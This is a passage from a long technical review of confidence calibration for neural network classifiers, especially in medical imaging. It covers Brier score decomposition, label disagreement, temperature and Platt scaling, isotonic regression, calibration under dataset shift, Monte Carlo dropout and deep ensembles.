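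$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The calibration part penalizes wrong probabilities, while the resolution part rewards sorting patients into groups with different risks. The last part depends only on the prevalence, so no model can change it. The three pneumonia predictors described earlier, each 90% accurate on 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, show how the parts combine.

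| Predictor | Calibration | Resolution | Irreducible | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Gives the ill 0.02 and the healthy 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| Gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.098 |

The constant prediction has the best total, so a Brier score alone is a poor guide to which model to develop further. The parts are more useful because they show how much recalibration could help. It could bring the score of the network that ranks patients perfectly down to 0. It could bring the overconfident network down to 0.055, and any further improvement would require telling patients apart better. The total can be calculated without bins, but the parts require them when nearly every patient has a different predicted probability, which brings back the problems described above.

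### From the top answer to every subgroup

The ECE of the 100 X-rays measures only how well calibrated the network's top answers are. Kumar and colleagues imagine a system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. If the system's top answers are calibrated, "benign" is right about half the time when it gets a 50% score. But the decision to order a biopsy may depend more on the 10% figure, which this ECE does not cover.

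Calibrating every class requires the probability of each label to match how often that label is correct. This is harder to establish because each class needs its own reliability diagram, and there may be only a handful of cases of a rare cancer. A still stricter standard requires outcomes among patients with the same full list of probabilities to occur in those proportions. Checking this takes far more bins. With five labels, four probabilities can vary freely, so dividing each into ten gives 10,000 bins. The confidence intervals of Sun and colleagues are guaranteed for at most the top three probabilities, although their test for perfect calibration has no such limit.

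A network can meet any of these standards overall but fail it in a subgroup. If its scores are 10 points too high for women and 10 points too low for men, a diagram that pools equal numbers of both can look perfect. Checking each subgroup requires enough patients in it. Based on figures from Roelofs and colleagues, 10,000 patients are barely enough to detect an overall error of 2%, and if they were divided into 20 subgroups of 500, only errors of around 10% or more would be detectable. Developers therefore have to choose a few subgroups that matter. Splitting cases by their true label can also expose large differences. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports much higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class in the clinical classifiers it examines, regardless of the number of bins.

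### When the label is an opinion

All of these measures compare a score with a label, and in medicine the label is often a doctor's judgment. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20%. What calibration should mean therefore depends on whether the score is supposed to predict if the patient has the disease or what doctors would diagnose.

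Hanada and Futami assume that each case has one true label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. Suppose a doctor marks 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones as ill, and a network correctly predicts a 0.30 probability of illness for a group in which 30% are sick. The doctor marks 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the group as ill, so recalibrating the network to the doctor's labels would raise its prediction to 0.41. A majority vote of three such doctors, erring independently, would mark 36% as ill, which is still too high, and collecting data from more patients would not remove the error.

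If the doctor's error rates are known, the corrected value is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30. Hanada and Futami estimate these rates from agreement among several annotators, without confirmed diagnoses. Their method requires the annotators' errors to be independent once the true label is fixed, and equally common at every score. Both conditions seem doubtful in medicine, where a faint lesion can be hard for every reader and for the network.

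In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) include expert disagreement in the ground truth by using as their target the probability that a randomly chosen expert would give each label. They studied what happens when developers recalibrate to the majority label instead. They focused mainly on temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number, the temperature. A higher temperature makes the scores less confident.

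If 70% of dermatologists would call each skin image in a set melanoma and 30% would call it a mole, the majority label is "melanoma" for every image, and log loss keeps falling as the melanoma score approaches 1. With individual opinions as the labels, log loss is lowest at a score of 0.70. Fitting the temperature to majority labels therefore sets it too low. In a simulated dataset with one group of cases split 70 to 30, temperature scaling cut the ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against randomly drawn opinions from 6.3% to 9.6%.

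Tao and colleagues compared the two targets on four public datasets, using two networks per dataset. The table gives the ECE against randomly drawn opinions for one of the two networks on each dataset.

| Dataset | Opinions per case | Before recalibration | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to all opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | About 51 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
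| ChaosNLI (pairs of sentences) | 100 | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 9, simulated | 25.9% | 18.7% | 9.8% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 5, simulated | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% |

Majority labels helped in all four settings, but much less than the full range of opinions did. The problem seems to be the labels rather than the simplicity of the method, because a far more flexible method fitted to majority labels did worse than temperature scaling in seven of eight comparisons. One randomly chosen opinion per case worked about as well as all of them, since single opinions still occur in the right proportions across many cases. A hospital could therefore have a randomly assigned doctor read each calibration case once, which is cheaper than collecting several readings and taking a vote.

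The results for skin lesions are weak evidence about real dermatologists, because Tao and colleagues generated the opinions from a table of how often doctors confuse one condition with another. A textbook melanoma therefore gets as much simulated disagreement as a doubtful one. Even real opinions can be a poor target. Among lesions that 70% of dermatologists would call melanoma, the share confirmed as melanoma under the microscope could be 40% or 95%, and the decision to treat depends on that second share. Where a later test can settle the diagnosis, its result is the better label.

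The spread of doctors' opinions is more directly useful for deciding which patients need a second doctor. Raghu and colleagues tried to predict this spread from photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. They trained a classifier on the doctors' grades and calculated the disagreement implied by its probabilities. They also trained a network to predict disagreement directly, measured as the chance that two grades drawn at random for the same image would differ.

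Estimating disagreement between doctors from a classifier's predicted grades is provably biased when the doctors have information that the network lacks, such as the patient's history. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but their histories lead every doctor to give one of them grade 1 and the other grade 3, so the doctors never disagree about either patient. A classifier given only the photograph learns a 50–50 split between the grades, which implies a 50% chance of disagreement. A network trained on disagreement learns that there is none.

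In practice the advantage was modest. The direct approach reached an AUROC of 0.78 in identifying images with high disagreement, against 0.77 for the best classifier. On a separate set of images, three specialists had discussed each case and agreed on a grade. Raghu and colleagues ranked these images by how far individual doctors' grades were from the agreed one. The direct scores matched that ranking about as well as grades from five doctors would, and the classifier's scores about as well as grades from four. Such a ranking can help a clinic decide which cases should get a second opinion when only a limited number are available. It does not give the probability that a diagnosis is wrong, and a case that every doctor misjudges in the same way would look safe.

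## Why are confidence scores wrong, and how far can they be corrected?

Developers train a classifier by lowering its log loss, usually called cross-entropy in machine learning. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but a large network can label its whole training set correctly, and further training can then lower the loss by making the network's scores more extreme.

### How training inflates the scores

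If the patient whose X-ray received logits of 4 for pneumonia and 1 for normal has pneumonia, the log loss is −ln 0.953, or 0.049. Doubling both logits cuts the loss to 0.002 without changing the predicted label. If the patient is healthy, doubling them raises the loss from 3.05 to 6.00. Wrong answers therefore keep the logits small, but a network that has fitted its training set no longer gets any of those cases wrong. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proves that scaling up the logits always raises the score of the chosen label, and shows the logits of one network growing throughout its training. They can keep growing because the loss on a case reaches zero only at a score of exactly 1, which would require infinite logits.

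Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, when they trained a 50-layer network for 350 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. After the 150th pass, the log loss and ECE on test images both began to rise. The rise in log loss came entirely from images the network misclassified. The network's confidence scores were becoming more extreme on right and wrong answers alike.

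Stopping training earlier can reduce overconfidence, but it also lowers accuracy. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss got worse. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the version of their network with the best ECE, its error rate was significantly higher. A developer who picks the most accurate version will therefore often pick an overconfident one.

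Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks are less well calibrated than older ones. A 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on two-label tasks. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of only 4.9% for an old five-layer design on CIFAR-100. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%. When they varied one feature at a time, the ECE rose with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network to speed up training) and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They do not claim to have shown causes, but the weight decay result fits the mechanism, since large weights produce large logits.

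### Training methods that lower the scores

Several common training methods push the other way. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct label with a slightly lower number. With $K$ labels and a smoothing strength $\lambda$, the targets become

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With two labels and $\lambda = 0.1$, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. A network that fits them perfectly will give a score of 0.95 to cases that it always gets right. CutMix, a way of mixing examples, pastes a piece of one training image onto another and mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas, so the network often trains on targets such as 70% cat and 30% dog. Entropy regularisation adds a penalty for concentrating the score on one label.

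Mukhoti and colleagues recommend another method, focal loss, which multiplies each case's log loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the score of the correct label. With $\gamma = 3$, the loss on a case with a score of 0.9 shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so raising that score further reduces the loss very little. In their experiments, focal loss gave better calibration than plain log loss. But it is not a proper scoring rule. For a group of patients of whom 90% are ill, the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest at a score of about 0.65. The method works because this downward bias offsets the upward bias from fitting a finite training set, but the two biases are not guaranteed to be equal.

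Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to label smoothing in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained copies of one network with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on increasingly corrupted photographs. Some smoothing always seemed to help, and the best amount depended on how bad the corruption was. But once they had recalibrated every copy, the one trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. Smoothing had lowered the scores overall without matching them any better to the difficulty of each image.

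*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a larger comparison of 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. Before recalibration, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks for networks trained from scratch. After recalibration, no special training loss consistently beat plain log loss. New training methods continue to appear, and the one in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower ECE than most of the methods it was compared with at every level of image corruption. Still, training for accuracy and correcting the scores afterwards seems to be the safest default.

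### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for logits that are too large is to divide them all by a temperature $T$ above 1. With logits of 4 and 1, the score for pneumonia is 0.95 at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2 and 0.5, and the score falls to 0.82. A temperature below 1 raises the score, which can correct an underconfident network.

To find $T$, the developer freezes the network, runs it on held-out labelled cases and stores the logits. The developer then tries different temperatures, which takes a fraction of a second, and keeps the one with the lowest average log loss. Suppose there are 100 held-out answers, each with a gap of 3 between its two logits, and 82 are right. The average log loss is 0.589 at $T = 1$, 0.471 at $T = 2$ and 0.493 at $T = 3$. The best value is very close to 2, where the confidence score is 0.82, the same as the share of right answers.

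The gap between logits varies from answer to answer, but the same temperature applies to all of them. At $T = 2$, a score of 0.73 becomes 0.62 and a score of 0.998 becomes 0.95. The largest logit stays the largest, so the labels and the accuracy do not change. With two labels, the order of the cases from most to least confident also stays the same, which limits how much recalibration can help in choosing cases to refer.

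### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and splines

Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, and some errors require that. One of the pneumonia predictors described earlier gives every answer a score of 0.99, although its "pneumonia" answers are right half the time and its "normal" answers almost 99% of the time. A single temperature can only lower both scores to 0.90. Platt scaling, which John Platt devised in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, adds a shift. It takes the logit $z$ for disease and computes

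$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimise the log loss on held-out cases. With $a = 0.48$ and $b = -2.2$, the predicted chance of pneumonia becomes 0.50 for the first group of answers and 0.012 for the second, and both are correct. The shift matters most for rare diseases. The earlier correction for a network trained with class weights of 0.99 and 0.01 is exactly Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -4.6$.

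Guo and colleagues extended the idea to many labels. Vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier and shift, and matrix scaling also lets each label's logit affect the others.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits a staircase that never goes down, placing the steps to minimise the squared error on held-out cases. The 100 X-rays used earlier to illustrate the ECE fall into four groups, with average scores of 0.60, 0.75, 0.92 and 0.98. The shares of right answers in these groups are 0.70, 0.70, 0.96 and 0.72. The group with the highest scores was right less often than the group below it, so isotonic regression merges the two into one step at 42 right answers out of 50, or 0.84. The new scores are 0.70, 0.70, 0.84 and 0.84.

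Isotonic regression fits a step function that can correct almost any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but each step may rest on few cases. If the 20 held-out patients with the lowest scores all turn out to be healthy, it gives later patients in that range a disease probability of exactly zero, even though 20 healthy patients in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Spline calibration instead fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces joined at fixed points. This avoids the jumps, but the curve is still more flexible than methods that fit only one or two numbers.

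Guo and colleagues compared most of these methods on images and text. The table shows the ECE for five of their networks.

| Task | Labels | Held-out cases | Uncorrected | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 872 | 6.6% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5,000 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
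| Bird species | 200 | 2,897 | 9.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.8% | Failed |

Temperature scaling worked well throughout. Vector scaling can learn a different multiplier for each label, but the multipliers it learned were nearly identical, so much of the error in these networks came from logits that were too large overall. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters using 5,000 images. It overfitted and increased the ECE.

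### How much held-out data each method needs

The table also suggests that the number of held-out cases per fitted quantity matters more than the total number. Guo and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic curve for each label, so on CIFAR-100 each curve had only about 50 positive examples. On film reviews, which had two labels, 872 cases were enough for isotonic regression to do slightly better than temperature scaling.

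If a network is right 85% of the time, 100 held-out cases are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 7 percentage points, 500 to within roughly 3, and 5,000 to within roughly 1. Temperature scaling mainly has to match average confidence to average accuracy, so a few hundred cases can remove a large error. Isotonic regression and splines need similar precision in each part of the confidence range, so they need several thousand cases if the curve has ten or so distinct levels.

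For a rare disease, how well confidence scores can be corrected depends mainly on the number of sick patients. Among 500 patients with a prevalence of 2%, about ten are ill, and a count of ten is compatible with a true prevalence from 1% to almost 4%. The shift in Platt scaling would be equally uncertain. As a safeguard, Platt used targets slightly inside 0 and 1. With ten sick patients, the target for "sick" becomes 11/12, which keeps the fitted scores from becoming extreme.

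### Newer networks and underconfidence

By 2021 it no longer looked as if accurate networks had to be overconfident. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare every patch with every other, were among the best calibrated. Guo and colleagues had studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Larger models within a family were usually slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated on badly corrupted ones. The amount of data used in pretraining, the first round of training on a large general collection, did not explain the differences. In one convolutional model, increasing the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million left the ECE after temperature scaling at about 1.85%. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the network's design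 mattered most, but they did not isolate its effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concluded that the literature had reached no agreement.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), using one trained model of each. They fitted the recalibration methods on 10% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and tested the models on the other 90%.

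The newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, and they were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had found overconfidence. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, so its scores averaged roughly 77%. The Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, but it barely changed the Swin Transformer's. Isotonic regression and splines did better than temperature scaling for every model. The isotonic regression result differs from the table above because Hekler and colleagues used a version that pools all the labels into a single curve, which gave it far more data to fit.

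Hekler and colleagues present their result as contradicting Minderer and colleagues, but the contradiction is smaller than it looks. Fitting one number removed most of ConvNeXt's calibration error and left it better calibrated than the Vision Transformer. Minderer and colleagues had also already found underconfidence in the only model family they studied that used label smoothing.

The cause in the newer models is uncertain. Hekler and colleagues suggest network design, pretraining, data augmentation (altering training images, such as by cropping or mixing them) and regularisation, but do not test them separately. Large-scale pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, since their Vision Transformer also had it. Heavy augmentation and regularisation seem more likely causes, because methods such as CutMix directly lower the targets.

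### Recalibration when the images change

Hekler and colleagues also tested the six models on 97 variants of ImageNet. Ninety-five had one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur or heavy compression, at one of five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them.

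As the corruption grew worse, all the models made more mistakes. The older models' ECE rose, as expected, but the newer models' fell. On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original photographs, while the older models' was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. These drops may come from the newer models' initial underconfidence rather than from robustness. Minderer and colleagues had already explained that confidence usually falls more slowly than accuracy as images get harder, so a model that starts out underconfident becomes well calibrated before it becomes overconfident.

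Recalibration can backfire because it removes that bias. Suppose a network's scores average 77% on clean images, where it is right 86% of the time, and a temperature below 1 raises them to 86%. On corrupted images its accuracy drops to 60%. The original scores might average 62% there, which is nearly right, but the rescaled scores might average 72%. EVA followed this pattern. Temperature scaling left its ECE 0.018 higher than no correction at the fourth level of corruption severity, and 0.034 higher at the fifth. Every other method that Hekler and colleagues tried also made EVA's calibration worse at those levels. Recalibration helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 and harmed it on ImageNet-A, while the older ResNet and Vision Transformer benefited on both.

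Scores are still worth correcting. Even after recalibration and under severe shift, the newer models had a lower ECE than the older ones. But a temperature fitted on clean images does not protect against miscalibration on worse ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify satellite images, reports that one model's ECE under heavy cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling on clear images and 0.403 after.

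Some methods try to prepare for the change. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) alters the held-out images before fitting the correction, but Roschewitz and colleagues point out that this works only as far as the altered images resemble those the network will meet. They had more success with a cruder method, which was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out set, at about a tenth of its size. This improved the calibration of single networks on shifted data in all eight tasks, and plain temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a method designed for shift. The textures probably help by raising the fitted temperature. However, they often worsened calibration on familiar images. The method therefore suits a developer who expects the images to change and prefers scores that are too low to scores that are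 too high.

**Medical images.** Hekler and colleagues took four of the designs, already trained on ImageNet, and trained them further on four medical collections: 780 breast ultrasounds, 10,015 skin photographs, more than 5,500 chest X-rays of children and 109,309 retinal scans. On all four collections, the two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. The breast result is weak evidence, because a test set drawn from 780 images is too small to show any but large differences in ECE. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections, ahead of isotonic regression and splines. They helped about as much on skin photographs as on ImageNet, but less on the other three collections.

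The newer models also lost their apparent robustness. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin photographs, the ECE rose with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the pattern on ImageNet came from how the models were trained rather than their design. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own images should therefore not assume the model's published calibration still holds.

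### Why one adjustment cannot repair a subgroup

Developers usually apply all of these methods to the network's outputs alone, so two patients with the same logits get the same corrected score, whatever else is known about them. In the earlier example, where scores are too high for women and equally too low for men, the errors cancel in the pooled data, and isotonic regression would not correct them even with more held-out cases.

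When groups differ in size, recalibration mostly fits the larger one. If 90% of a hospital's patients are adults, and a score of 0.90 is right 90% of the time for adults but 60% of the time for children, it is right 87% of the time overall. Recalibration would lower the score to 0.87, which is 3 points too low for adults and still 27 points too high for children.

The remedy is to fit a separate correction for each group. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) does this for groups of similar data sources, and *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a method with one temperature for each label. Both need more data than a single correction does. If a reliable temperature takes about 500 cases and children are a tenth of the patients, the hospital needs about 5,000 labelled cases to include enough children, and about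 50,000 for a group that makes up 1% of patients. Someone also has to know in advance which groups differ.

Other methods set a temperature for each image, so they don't need named groups. The temperature can depend, for example, on how far the image's internal features in the network are from those of the training images. Roschewitz and colleagues added a correction of this kind to several standard methods. It helped substantially on mammograms, had little effect on chest X-rays, and made some of the methods worse on microscope slides of tissue.

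## What do Bayesian methods and ensembles add?

Recalibration adjusts the output of one trained network. Retraining the network from different random starting weights may produce one that fits the training X-rays equally well but gives a new patient a very different score. Bayesian methods and ensembles run many versions of a network on each patient, average their scores and measure how much the scores vary.

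### The ideal average

Write $\theta$ for one complete setting of a network's weights and $D$ for the training data. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each setting by the probability that setting gives to the training labels, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$. The prediction for a new patient with image $x$ averages over every possible setting:

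$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. Suppose only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they gave a patient pneumonia scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20. The weighted average is 0.475 + 0.18 + 0.04, or about 0.70. Ordinary training keeps only the most probable setting, so the score would be 0.95.

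Averaging the predictions of several networks should change confidence most for unusual patients. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a case far from the training data, to which a single fitted network gives a probability of 1. Other networks that fit the same data give different predictions for that case, so their average is much less confident.

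A real network has millions of weights, so nobody can compute the integral exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long series of weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability, is often too slow for large networks, as *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes. Even an exact answer would depend on the prior, and it's hard to choose a sensible prior for millions of weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, add that exact averaging does not guarantee good predictions when new cases differ from the training data.

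### Variational inference and the Laplace approximation

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$, typically a separate bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the curves to minimise

$$-\int q(\theta)\,\log p(D \mid \theta)\, d\theta \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

The first term is the training log loss, averaged over networks drawn from $q$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Minimising their sum brings $q$ as close to the posterior as its simple shape allows. Each weight needs a centre and a width, which doubles the number of parameters, and Gal and Ghahramani note that training also takes longer. Separate curves also cannot represent dependence between weights. If only the sum of two weights affects the output, one can rise while the other falls by the same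 amount without changing the fit. Separate curves cover only a short stretch of those combinations, so they understate the uncertainty.

The Laplace approximation takes a network trained in the usual way and fits a bell curve around its final weights, using the curvature of the loss there. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data determine that weight precisely and its curve is narrow. For a single weight, the variance is one divided by the second derivative of the loss (summed over the training cases, with the prior's penalty included), so a second derivative of 25 gives a standard deviation of 0.2. The full calculation needs an entry for every pair of weights, which is impractical for millions of them. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, therefore apply it only to the last layer. This takes little compute and no retraining, but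 it accounts only for weights near one solution.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, which reduces overfitting. Developers normally turn it off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on:

1. Train the network with dropout, switching off each unit with a fixed probability, such as 0.1 or 0.2.
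2. For a new patient, switch off a random set of units and record the output probabilities.
3. Repeat this $T$ times on the same image, with a new random set each time.
4. Average the $T$ results to get the prediction, and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" showed that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process, where the approximate posterior $q$ is a distribution over networks with randomly deleted units. The main attraction is that a network that already uses dropout needs no further training, and the $T$ forward passes used to estimate uncertainty can run in parallel.

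### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a method that needs no approximate posterior:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, as the training penalty.
2. Create $M$ copies of the network with different random starting weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffling the cases differently each time.
4. Run all $M$ networks on the new patient and average their probabilities.

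An optional step trains each network on copies of its training cases that are altered slightly to increase the loss. Five networks take five times as much computation as one, both in training and for each patient.

Averaging the members' predictions guarantees that the log loss on each case is no higher than the members' average log loss. If two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, while their average prediction of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69.

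Averaging the members' predictions does not guarantee better calibration. The averaged prediction's confidence never exceeds the members' average confidence, and it is lower when they choose different labels. This helps if the members are overconfident, but if they are underconfident, like the newer image models that Hekler and colleagues tested, it makes the ensemble even more underconfident.

Whether ensembles count as Bayesian is disputed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguish them from Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one parameter setting is correct and concentrates on it as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which may work better when no single setting is correct. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles perform exact posterior averaging if the prior is itself learned from the data. Such a prior can put all its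 probability on the few settings that training found, so that averaging over them gives the exact result. This unifies the two methods but gives little extra reason to trust the members' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, because a prior fitted to the training data need not reflect the uncertainty that remains after seeing those data.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which for two labels runs from 0 bits when one label is certain to 1 bit at 50/50. Let member $m$ give label $k$ the probability $p_{mk}$, and let $\bar{p}_k$ be the average over the $M$ members. The entropy of the average prediction is

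$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_k \bar{p}_k \log_2 \bar{p}_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log_2 \bar{p}_k$$

Replacing $\log_2 \bar{p}_k$ with $\log_2 p_{mk} - \log_2 (p_{mk}/\bar{p}_k)$ splits this into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log_2 \frac{p_{mk}}{\bar{p}_k}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

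The first part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and the second is the average KL divergence of those predictions from their mean. Researchers usually interpret the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. The second part is zero only if all the members agree. It also equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much someone would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which member was right.

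Three pairs of models, each with an average disease probability of 0.5, show what the split adds:

| Members' disease probabilities | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 and 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A user who sees only the average would treat all three patients alike. The split suggests that the first patient needs another kind of test and the last needs a better model, since each member is certain about the last patient and one of them must be wrong.

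Only the average matters for the treatment threshold, though, because it is the estimate of the patient's risk. A doctor cannot tell from a mutual information of 0.53 bits how often such answers are wrong, because mutual information is not an error rate. Developers have to check either number against outcomes, as the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) insists for wearable pulse sensors.

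### The pulse-sensor evaluation

In *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, one of the broadest recent medical comparisons, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) tested eight techniques on photoplethysmography signals. Photoplethysmography, which many smartwatches use, shines light into the skin and measures how much returns as blood pulses through it. One task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 25-second recordings from the wrist. They trained two networks, a simple AlexNet and a larger ResNet, on about 106,000 recordings from 88 people and tested them on 15,377 recordings from 24 others.

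The table gives some of the results, with the figure for AlexNet first and ResNet second. Lower is better throughout. UCE (uncertainty calibration error) compares the entropy of predictions with how often they are wrong. Bench and colleagues describe their ECE as averaging squared gaps, so its values may not be comparable with ECEs from other studies.

| Method | ECE | UCE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
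| Single network | 0.122 / 0.098 | 0.060 / 0.062 | 1.153 / 1.169 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.071 / 0.087 | 0.046 / 0.055 | 0.880 / 1.053 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.076 / 0.074 | 0.043 / 0.054 | 0.927 / 0.973 |
| Dropout, then isotonic regression | 0.048 / 0.055 | 0.124 / 0.133 | 0.734 / 0.712 |
| Ensemble, then isotonic regression | 0.062 / 0.050 | 0.126 / 0.129 | 0.705 / 0.682 |

Both dropout and the ensemble improved on the single network by all three measures. Dropout had lower ECE and log loss than the ensemble with AlexNet, but the ensemble had lower values with ResNet. Bench and colleagues had expected ensembles to do better, because they may capture more of the variety in the true posterior, but found no evidence that they did. They suggest that a higher dropout rate might have produced a larger difference between the two methods. The test set had only 24 people, five of them without atrial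 fibrillation, so small differences are very weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Isotonic regression gave the best ECE and log loss but more than doubled the UCE. Much of this conflict seems to come from the UCE itself. Desai and Bench, in *Evaluating uncertainty calibration in deep learning*, give the example of a 30/70 prediction, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the network is calibrated, such predictions are wrong 30% of the time, yet the UCE would count the 0.58 difference between entropy and error rate as miscalibration. An overconfident network has lower entropies and can get a better UCE for that reason alone. Bench and colleagues also attribute the conflict to the mismatch between entropies and error rates.

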